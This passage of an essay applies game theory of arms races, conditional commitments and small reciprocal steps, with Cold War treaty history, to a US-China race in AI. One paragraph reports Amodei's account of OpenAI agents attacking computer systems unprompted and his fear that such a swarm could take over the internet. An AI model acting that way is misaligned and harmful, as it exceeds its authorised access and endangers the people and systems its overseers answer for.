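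With the payoffs of the numerical prisoner's dilemma, this much reciprocity is too little to justify restraining first. A state facing such second movers would get about 3.2 on average by restraining and 3.8 by racing. Restraint would be the better choice only if at least 58% of second movers reciprocated.

Reciprocity is not a fixed trait either. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had 138 American online workers and 152 Nottingham students play eight versions of the game. Depending on the payoffs, between 27% and 48% of the workers were conditional cooperators, meaning that they cooperated if and only if the first mover did. More than 70% of the subjects in each group changed their strategy at least once. Subjects cooperated less when they stood to gain more from exploiting the first mover, but cooperated more when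 exploitation would do the first mover greater harm. In a race for a decisive advantage, both the exploiter's gain and the victim's loss would be very large, so the first effect would discourage cooperation and the second would encourage it. These findings also come from individuals playing for small sums, whereas a government that moves first is responsible for a whole country.

Moving in sequence helps more when the same two players meet repeatedly. Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, note that the order of moves does not change when cooperation can be an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. But in their experiment, sequential moves raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were middling. The second mover does not have to guess what the other player will do that round,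 which seems to matter even where the theory allows cooperation under either order.

Moving in sequence can also make things worse, as it does in chicken. In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009), pairs contributed to something that benefited both. In one version of the game, they contributed less in total when one went first than when both chose at once. The theory predicts this because the first mover can give little and leave the other to make up the difference. However, first movers gained less from going first than predicted.

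### Words and track records

States rarely see a rival make an irrevocable first move, and more often have to rely on its announcements or past conduct. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared these two kinds of information in all three games. They had 260 subjects, mostly Pittsburgh undergraduates, play ten rounds of each game with a different partner every round. One group knew nothing about their partners. In a second group, one randomly chosen member of each pair sent a non-binding message about what they intended to do. In a third group, one member learned what the other had done in the previous round against somebody else.

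| Share of cooperative choices | No information | Message | Past action seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Stag hunt | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Chicken | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Messages were most reliable in the stag hunt, where 92% of the subjects who announced cooperation went on to cooperate, compared with 51% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust threshold in this stag hunt was 75%. Without information, only about 60% of partners cooperated, so it was safer to defect. Partners who sent a cooperative message cooperated at a rate well above the threshold, and 98% of the subjects who received such a message cooperated. Past actions were the better guide in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken. However, Duffy and Feltovich ran only three to five sessions per condition, and the differences in cooperation between messages and observation are not statistically significant.

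The success of messages in the stag hunt may not carry over to a race. A defector in this stag hunt gets 55 points whatever the partner does, so it gains nothing by lying. In the numerical stag hunt, a state that plans to race gets 5 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it would announce restraint anyway. The game theorist Robert Aumann conjectured, as Charness (2000) reports in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, that in such a game an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do". Messages also lose their value if conduct contradicts them. In a follow-up experiment, described in *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich found that several signals improved results when they all pointed to the same action and made them worse when they did not.

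### What binding adds, and what a joint start adds

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state still gains from racing even if it can observe its rival and talk to it. A binding agreement removes that gain if the penalty for a breach is greater than 2, which is what a state gains by racing while its rival restrains itself. A penalty of 2.1 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each state does better to restrain itself if it expects its rival to do the same, but slightly better to race if it expects its rival to race (0.9 rather than 0.8). If the penalty is above 2.2, each state does better to restrain itself whatever it expects of the other. When each state signed makes no difference.

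A joint start has a narrower use. Suppose the agreement runs for ten years and the prisoner's dilemma payoffs accrue every year. If both states start together, each collects 60. If one starts a year early, it collects 54.8 and its rival 62. The early starter gets 5.2 less than it would from a joint start, but still more than the 30 it would get from ten years of joint racing. Even starting five years early would leave it better off than joint racing, provided its rival really did stop racing after those five years.

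This holds for an open-ended build-up. In a race with a finishing line, the rival may win during the gap, and its promises about what it will do afterwards are then worth little. A joint start is valuable when one side could exploit the other's brief exposure before the other could respond. Otherwise it is a convenience that makes a deal fairer and easier to defend at home, and two states that could bind themselves would be foolish to give up the deal because they could not start together.

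### Promises that depend on promises

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), analysed promises as moves in a game. In a prisoner's dilemma where the second state sees the first state's move, the second state's freedom to race hurts it, because the first state expects it to race and so races too. If the second state could bind itself to answer restraint with restraint, the first would get 6 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it would restrain. The second state would gain 3 by giving up the option to race in response to restraint. Schelling remarks that companies have a "right" to be sued as well as a right to sue, and that the "right" to be sued is valuable because nobody would lend to a borrower who could not be held to a promise.

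A sincere promise does not help if the other side has no reason to believe it. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Both would gain if the prisoner could make a believable promise of silence. One solution is for the prisoner to confess to something shameful, which the kidnapper could reveal if the prisoner informed on him.

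The promise also has to be conditional. If the second state bound itself to restrain unconditionally, it would invite the first to race and collect 8. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the second state needs no special device to make it race if the first races, since that is already its best reply. In chicken it does need one, because it would rather give way. Its conditional commitment would then bind it to take part in a disaster if the first did not hold back, which is much harder to believe.

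If neither state goes first, each might promise, "I will restrain if you restrain." Both states keep their word if both restrain, but they also keep it if both race, because neither promise's condition has been met. Two promises that each depend on the other state's conduct can therefore leave open whether either state will restrain.

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) resolves this circularity by making each promise depend on the text of the other. Each player hands the decision to a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose one state submits a program that restrains if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. If the other state submits the same text, both restrain and get 6. If it submits anything else, the first state races and the other gets at most 3. Neither can gain by changing its program, so joint restraint is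 an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without any penalty.

Matching texts exactly is fragile, because one extra comma would set off a race between two otherwise equivalent programs. Later work proposed more robust methods. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) presents programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) uses programs that usually simulate the opponent and copy its choice, but occasionally cooperate without simulating it, so that two such programs do not simulate each other forever.

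Kalai, Kalai and colleagues generalised the idea in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). In their model, each player may choose a commitment device whose action depends on the other player's device, or decline to commit. They proved that, in any two-player game, such commitments can support every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own.

### Too many bargains

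This result is less encouraging than it sounds, because it covers many unattractive bargains. In the numerical prisoner's dilemma, each state can secure 3 by racing. Conditional commitments can therefore support joint restraint, which gives each state 6, but they can also support a lottery that yields joint restraint half the time and lets one state race alone the other half. The lottery gives the favoured state 7 and the other 3.4, which is still more than the other would get without a deal. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium. Conditional promises make cooperation possible, but the states must still settle whose terms to cooperate on.

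In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005), players can make binding offers to pay each other depending on what everyone does. Even when they have full information and contracts cost nothing to make, the players do not always reach the outcome with the highest total payoff.

The race shows why. A state might offer to pay its rival to hold back while it races alone. The offer must raise the rival's payoff from 0.8 to just above 3, which costs the paying state 2.2 and leaves it with 5.8. That is slightly less than the 6 it would get from joint restraint, so joint restraint can survive. But if the danger from a lone racer is 15% instead of 20%, the same offer leaves the paying state with 6.35. Each state would then rather pay the other to hold back than join it in holding back, and joint restraint, worth 12 in total, cannot give both of them 6.35.

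Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that do not require the players to settle who gets the better deal. Their example is a game of chicken in which melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part with its navy or by diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both announce, each gets 2, and if both send their navies, each loses 10. Each country may expect to be the one that gets 5, in which case no outcome can satisfy both.

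They can still agree on a procedure in which each writes its choice on a piece of paper and they turn the papers over together. A table fixed in advance then converts the result into real actions, with public randomness where necessary. The country that would have won still gets 5 on average, but the loser gets 2 instead of 0. If both announce, each gets 3.2, and they lose less from a clash on paper than from one at sea. (The source's conversion rule makes that loss 4, although its table gives 5.5.) The gain depends on both countries playing the paper game as they would have played the real one.

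Such a scheme needs only commitments that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. Programs that read each other require far more, because each side must know how the other will decide. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think that kind of transparency is unattainable when people make the decisions in their heads. A state can publish a law committing it to restraint if its rival also shows restraint, but the rival can't know how officials will apply the law, and the legislature can repeal it.

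*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies conditional commitment to an AI race. Safe development is slower and costs more, while unsafe development may end in a disaster that wipes out the racer's gains. If unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast, the model produces a dilemma when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, because developers choose the unsafe course although safety would be better for all. Below that range, speed is better for everyone, and above it, developers choose safety on their own.

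In a model by Han and colleagues, two developers can pledge to act safely before they race, and the pledge stands only if both agree. A developer that breaks it is slowed down by the other party or by an outside institution, while one that refuses to pledge may go as fast as it likes. Han and colleagues report that this produces more safety in the dilemma range than punishment alone, without slowing anyone down where the risk is low. However, the model uses a population of 100 players who copy whoever is doing well, and two governments have no such population to learn from. The sanction also works only if someone can slow a cheat down, which rival powers find difficult.

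### Entry-into-force clauses

Most arms control treaties use a simpler form of conditional commitment. They bind nobody until particular states have ratified them, or formally consented to their terms. A state can therefore ratify first without being bound alone. The US Senate approved New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in December 2010, and the Russian parliament followed in January 2011. The treaty took effect for both countries in February, when their foreign ministers exchanged the ratification documents in Munich. As with the barbers' leases, the parties made their decisions one after the other and the commitments took effect together.

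States can add their own conditions. Russia's parliament approved the earlier START I treaty in November 1992, but refused to let it take effect until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine joined in December 1994, and START I entered into force on the same day.

When a treaty takes effect only after certain named states ratify it, each additional state named is another that can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 listed states have ratified it. India, which was listed without its consent, refused to sign. By 2023 eight of the 44 had still not ratified, including the United States and China, and in November of that year Russia withdrew its own ratification to match the American position. Yet all three powers had announced in the 1990s that they would stop test explosions,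 and none openly tested for decades afterwards. Apparently each preferred not to test as long as the others did not, as in a stag hunt, and restraint of that kind can last without a treaty in force.

An entry-into-force clause makes one state's obligation depend on the other's consent, but not on the other's behaviour once the treaty is in force. States rely on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties for that second condition. Under the Convention, a serious breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end the treaty. Together, the two rules come close to an "if, and only if" commitment. They leave a gap between signature and entry into force, when signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose but may otherwise carry on as before. Arms control treaties also usually let a party leave at a few months' notice, so the commitment can be withdrawn.

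### Who goes first: the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was trying to build one. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

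Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months after it took effect. Arrangements for control would follow, and the veto would remain.

Both proposals aimed for a world without national atomic bombs, but each would have left the other side exposed during the transition. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to give up its own programme and open its territory while the Americans still had their bombs and could judge for themselves whether the controls were good enough. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs, its only advantage, before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. In terms of the basic game, each government was asking the other to accept S for a time and trust that C would follow.

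A joint start would not have solved this. A government can dismantle a bomb in days but needs years to build an inspectorate, so the two states could not have exchanged one for the other at a single moment. American scientists would also still have known how to make a bomb. If the agreement had collapsed after both sides had complied, the United States could have rebuilt its arsenal long before the Soviet Union had one.

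It is doubtful whether any order of steps would have been acceptable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and showed no sign of wanting to trade it away. Some historians also think Baruch's stand on the veto ensured that Moscow would refuse the American offer. If either government preferred an arms race to the available forms of control, the situation was Deadlock, and the quarrel over who should go first was a pretext for refusing. In December 1946, the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

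## Restraint in small reciprocal steps

Baruch and Gromyko each asked the other's government to make an enormous concession before it got anything back. Two states can reduce the risk of conceding first, as Jervis suggested, by dividing their restraint into small steps and exchanging them one at a time. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If one pays the full million first, the other may not pay. If they pay in many small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one instalment at a time.

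### Ten steps instead of one

Suppose each of two states can make a concession, such as scrapping a class of missiles, that lowers its own payoff by 6 and raises the other's by 10. If both concede, each gains 4. If only one does, it loses 6 and the other gains 10. If neither does, both payoffs stay at 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 10, C = 4, R = 0 and S = −6.

Now suppose they divide the concession into ten equal steps. Each step lowers the payoff of the side taking it by 0.6 and raises the other side's by 1. They exchange one step at a time, and each side stops for good as soon as the other fails to deliver.

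| Step at which one state cheats | What the cheat saves | Later gains it gives up | Victim's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.0 |

The most a state can lose is now 0.6 instead of 6, and from the third step on, a state that is betrayed still comes out ahead. A state that cheats during the first eight steps gives up more than it saves, provided the exchange would otherwise have run to the end.

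Small steps also make it easier to go first. A state that makes its whole concession first needs to be at least 60% sure that its rival will follow. If it risks only the first step, and a rival that matches that step would match the rest, it needs to be only about 13% sure.

Both states know that the tenth step in the table is the last, so neither has a reason to take it. That removes the reason to take the ninth, and so on back to the first, as in the RAND model with a known last round. In practice, people do not reason so strictly. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had students play many ten-round series of a prisoner's dilemma, and reported in 1986 that experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end. Two governments might also cooperate until near the end, but each would wonder when the other meant to stop.

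One remedy is to set no final exchange, so that another may always follow. A state that keeps its word then gains 0.4 now and 0.4 at every later exchange, while one that cheats gains 1 now and nothing afterwards. A state gains at least as much on average by keeping its word as by cheating if the chance of another exchange is at least 60%.

Another remedy is to make each step a little smaller than the one before. If the first step is worth 1 and each later step is worth 90% of the previous one, the steps add up to 10 but never run out, and a side that cheats at any step gives up six times what it saves. In practice, the steps eventually become too small to carry out, because a country can't scrap a fraction of a missile.

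Arms control treaties often work in phases. START I gave each side seven years to cut its deployed missiles and bombers to a total of 1,600, with interim limits of 2,100 after three years and 1,900 after five. Catherine and Jean-Pierre Langlois analysed such agreements in *Engineering Cooperation* (2001) and argued that states can design the phases so that each side has a reason to carry out the next one.

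In the model in Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), some players want a lasting partnership, others would rather betray it, and neither player knows which kind the other is. Two players who want a partnership can build one, however pessimistic they are at first, if they start with small enough stakes and raise them over time. If the stakes rise too fast, an untrustworthy partner will behave well until they are worth stealing. Good conduct when the stakes are low is therefore weak evidence of good conduct when they are high. The ten equal steps have the same weakness, because a state that means to cheat does best by waiting until near the end.

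The two sides must also agree on what counts as an equal step, which is hard if one is strong in submarines and the other in land-based missiles. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models states that first bargain over a deal and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. The more the states value the future, the easier the deal is to enforce, but the more reason they have to hold out for better terms. An open-ended series of exchanges could therefore be slow to begin but easy to sustain.

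### Initiatives without an agreement

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reduce tension without bargaining, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One state announces a series of conciliatory steps, carries out the first on schedule, and invites the other to respond in whatever form it likes. It continues taking steps for a while even without a response. Each step should be public and easy to check, and none may weaken the state's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. If the other side responds, the steps get larger. If it tries to exploit them, the first state resists firmly and then resumes the offer.

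Under GRIT, unlike instalments, the first state accepts some losses from unanswered steps. In the worked example, it loses 1.8 over three such steps, which is reasonable for a fair chance of gaining 4. It persists because a suspicious rival is likely to dismiss a single gesture as a trick. Svenn Lindskold reviewed laboratory experiments in 1978 and found support for several of Osgood's rules, including announcing a conciliatory step before taking it. But the subjects of such experiments do not have to justify unanswered concessions to generals and legislatures.

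### Where the method breaks down

Some forms of restraint cannot be divided into small steps. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the Second World War, urged Washington to postpone the first test of a hydrogen bomb and seek an agreement that nobody would conduct one. A country could either conduct such a test or refrain, with no partial step in between. The United States conducted its test in November.

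A second difficulty arises if a lead becomes decisive beyond some threshold. In the worked example, a state that cheats saves 0.6 at whichever step it does so. But suppose cheating at the sixth step would also carry it past the threshold, where it would gain 10. The threat to withhold the last four exchanges, worth 1.6 in all, would not deter it. Since neither state knows where the threshold is, each has to treat every step as though it might be the decisive one.

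Dividing a concession into smaller steps makes it safer only if the states also have time to exchange the extra steps. Suppose the exchange is open-ended, but there is a 5% chance each month that somebody wins the race and the exchange ends. If the states exchange steps monthly, there is a 95% chance of another exchange, well above the 60% they need. If they exchange steps once a year, the chance falls to 54%, and a state gains more by cheating than by cooperating. Making the steps smaller would not help, because it reduces the gain from cheating and the gain from continued cooperation in the same proportion.

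AI may advance too quickly for small reciprocal steps. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Diplomats have rarely negotiated anything important that quickly.

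### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did too. It had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so Washington regarded the offer as propaganda. But in August scientists from both blocs reported that a network of monitoring posts could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks were to open in Geneva.

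All three powers hurried to test before the deadline, and the United States carried out 37 tests in seven weeks. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off for the time being. All three then stopped testing for almost three years, although they had signed nothing and had no inspectors in each other's countries.

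The testing moratorium was fragile. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and two days later it did. It carried out more than fifty tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States tested underground within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

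For almost three years, the moratorium worked much as the theory of small steps would predict. A country that skipped a few months of tests gave up little, and it could expect to detect a rival's large explosion in the atmosphere and respond in kind. But Soviet weapons designers had kept working during the pause, so when testing resumed they had a large stock of designs to try. A state that broke the moratorium therefore gained as many steps over its rival as it had secretly prepared, rather than just one. Restraint in small steps is much less safe if a state can save up breaches in this way and commit them all at once.

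Small steps helped again in 1963. On 10 June, President Kennedy announced in a speech that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. On 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty covered only tests they could detect from a distance. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated that year's exchange of gestures as a real-world trial of an approach like Osgood's. The result was partial, since both superpowers went on testing underground for decades.

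### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush called on Moscow to do the same but did not make the American measures conditional on a Soviet response. On 5 October Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

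This exchange took eight days, whereas START I, which the two presidents had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. By May 1992 Moscow had brought the tactical warheads stationed in other former Soviet republics back to Russia, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. Together the two states took many thousands of warheads out of service.

Moving quickly left neither side able to inspect what the other did with its warheads. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments. Russia disputed this, and the 1991 announcements provided no way to settle the matter.

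These initiatives are good evidence that reciprocal restraint can be fast, but poor evidence that it can overcome a dilemma. By September 1991 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and American nuclear artillery in Germany had almost nothing left to deter. Washington was more afraid that Moscow would lose control of its own warheads. The United States would probably have been better off without these weapons even if Moscow had kept all of its own, which means S was above R. A state in that position can go first and hope the other side follows. Going first is much harder in a race where each power expects to need what it would be giving up.

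### "AI safety in parallel"

Some measures against the dangers of AI may be worth taking even if the other power does not reciprocate. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2026) doubts that the two powers can reach binding agreements "with real teeth" at present. He proposes that each reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel" and regards binding agreements as a bonus.

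The two governments would still talk. They could share warnings about new threats and methods of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. Some of these methods might also help a rival build stronger models. Sheehan would accept a small gain in the rival's capability, such as from a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The talks would also show each side how seriously the other takes the dangers. If American officials know nothing about Chinese safeguards, they will assume the worst, and Chinese officials will do the same about American ones. Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's promises, but experts who question each other at length can usually tell who has thought about a risk and who is repeating a prepared answer.

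Strictly speaking, this is not graduated reciprocity, because no step depends on the other side's response. The approach works for measures where S is above R. There may be many of these, since a government has its own reasons to want models that do not help terrorists. Sheehan points out that China has introduced the world's most extensive AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation.

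The approach helps less when safety measures slow development a lot. A laboratory can delay its next model by a week for extra tests without falling far behind, but not by a year. Better knowledge of the other side could still help in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Sheehan accepts that parallel safety "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

He also warns against using the talks to trade more safety from China for fewer American export controls on chips, because he thinks a state will not do good safety work as a grudging concession. That may be true of research, but it is less convincing for limits that inspectors could check by counting, such as the START I limit on missiles, which the Soviet Union could keep without believing in it.

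### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, though he does not insist on their order. One company can take the first step alone. Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its competitors, and called on governments to require it of the others. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify the other's compliance.

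The first step follows Osgood's advice closely. It is public, outsiders can check it, and it gives up little of Anthropic's lead. It has also had some response at home. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators and that a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry. The essay then proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider pacing of the frontier.

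The speed limits are a much larger concession than the evaluators. If democratic countries adopted them before China agreed to anything, they would be the only side slowing down in the race between states, even if they coordinated well with each other. Amodei thinks their lead gives them room to do this, though how long a leader can wait is a separate question. He also wants the United States to maintain its export controls while it seeks China's cooperation. To Beijing, the plan would therefore combine a conciliatory step with a hostile one, which is likely to obscure the signal Osgood wanted such steps to send.

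In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but he disputes Amodei's hope that a leading company with good practices will pull the others up in a "race to the top". He argues that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead, which makes its competitors race too. He also considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a small step in safety could come with a larger acceleration of the race.

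### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have taken some small steps of their own. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working-level contacts could stabilise relations.

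The channel's purpose is still vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that by mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

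The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on the speech, he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. The report adds that Trump agreed to the channel in September but later said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to another report, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

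Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers an interview from the day after the meeting, in which Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The US government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting.

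None of these steps limits the race. A limit would bar both states from doing something, such as training a model above a certain size before a certain date, and would slow them both somewhat. The dialogue and the channel don't slow either country. The understanding on military decisions comes closer because it forbids something, but it restricts how armies use AI, not how fast either country develops it. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the understanding.

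The Cold War had a similar division. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". It gave their leaders a quick way to clear up misunderstandings, but it did not limit weapons. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads that year to about 40,000 in 1986.

A working incident channel might make restraint slightly harder to reach. Suppose the channel cut the danger of joint racing in the numerical stag hunt from 0.6 to 0.5. Each state's payoff from joint racing would rise from 2 to 2.5, and the trust it needed before holding back would rise from 60% to 67%. The channel would still be worth having, because it would make both states safer if the race continued.

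The dialogue could still lead to a limit if the two governments used it to prepare one. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use the talks to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Neither measure would slow anyone down at first, but both would shorten the time needed for larger reciprocal steps later, which matters because the race may not allow nine years of negotiation.

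## Doubt about what the other side wants

The talks between Washington and Beijing may also change what each government believes about the other's aims. These beliefs matter because a small doubt about a rival's aims can be enough to start a race that both states would rather avoid. In the stag hunt described earlier, each state knows that its rival doesn't want to exploit it, but real governments can't see each other's payoffs.

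### How fear spreads

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that choose simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons. Arming lowers a state's payoff by c, which only that state knows. Part of c is money, but it also depends on things outsiders can hardly measure, such as how much a leader enjoys the prestige of new weapons or would rather spend on reducing poverty. If both states arm, each gets −c. If only one arms, it gets m − c, where m is the value of being ahead, and its rival gets −d. If neither arms, both get 0.

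A state whose cost is below m arms whatever its rival does. Any other state likes joint restraint best, but would arm if it expected its rival to. Suppose it thinks the rival will arm with probability p. Its average payoff is (1 − p)m − c if it arms and −pd if it does not, so it arms if

c < m + p(d − m).

Let m be 0.1 and d be 1.2, and let every cost between 0 and 1 be equally likely. A state then arms if its cost c is below 0.1 + 1.1p, where p is the chance that its rival arms. States with costs below 0.10 arm whatever they expect of their rival, so every state faces at least a 10% chance of an armed rival. States with costs below 0.21 therefore arm too. This raises p to at least 0.21 and the limit to 0.33, and repeating the reasoning raises the limit to 0.46, 0.61, 0.77 and 0.95. At the eighth step, every state arms.

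The two states are certain to race, even though there is an 81% chance that both like joint restraint best. If m were only 0.001, so that one state in a thousand would arm in any case, fear would still spread to every state after 30 steps of reasoning. Officials may well stop reasoning long before the thirtieth step, so a race is less certain than the model implies. Still, Baliga and Sjöström show that governments could understand the spiral perfectly and be unable to escape it, whereas Jervis had thought that such spirals arise partly because governments do not understand them.

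Their general condition, the multiplier condition, uses F(c), the share of states with a cost of c or less. If F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c, racing is the only equilibrium, however small m is. In effect, the condition holds when the states more eager to arm than any given state are always numerous enough to frighten that state into arming as well. If the condition fails and m is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some states hold back.

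Fear can stop spreading if being the unarmed side is less terrible or if eager states are rarer. The table shows the cost below which states arm at each step.

| Step | d = 1.2, all costs equally likely | d = 0.6, all costs equally likely | d = 1.2, low costs rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 8 | All arm | 0.20 | 0.11 |

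With d at 0.6, the process stops once every state with a cost below 0.20 arms, and there is a 64% chance that neither state arms. (This example drops Baliga and Sjöström's assumption that d is larger than any state's cost, so the most reluctant states would not arm even against an armed rival.) In the last column, F(c) is c², so only 1% of states have costs below 0.10. Fear then leads very few other states to arm, although everyone arming is still an equilibrium too.

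Knowing one side's motives is also enough. In the first example, if everyone knows that one state's cost is above 0.21, there is an equilibrium in which that state holds back and its rival arms only 10% of the time. A power can therefore calm a race by making its own intentions clear, even if its rival's intentions remain unknown.

### What talk can achieve

The two states could tell each other that they want peace. Game theorists call such non-binding messages cheap talk. As in the numerical stag hunt, even a state that intends to arm has a reason to sound peaceful.

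Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk is informative, provided m is small. Before choosing whether to arm, each state calls itself a dove or a hawk. States with the lowest costs, the "very tough", say dove and then arm. The "fairly tough", whose costs are slightly higher, say hawk. The rest, the "normal" states, say dove and do not arm if the other side also says dove. If one side says dove and the other hawk, both arm. If both say hawk, neither arms, because each has shown that it is not very tough.

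A state that calls itself a dove has the best chance of facing an unarmed rival, but it can't be sure what the rival will do. Calling itself a hawk usually leads to a race, but the state then knows what to expect and never ends up unarmed against an armed rival. Fairly tough states value this certainty most, so they call themselves hawks. A normal state that hears "dove" can then rule them out, which gives it less reason to fear its rival and breaks the chain of fear.

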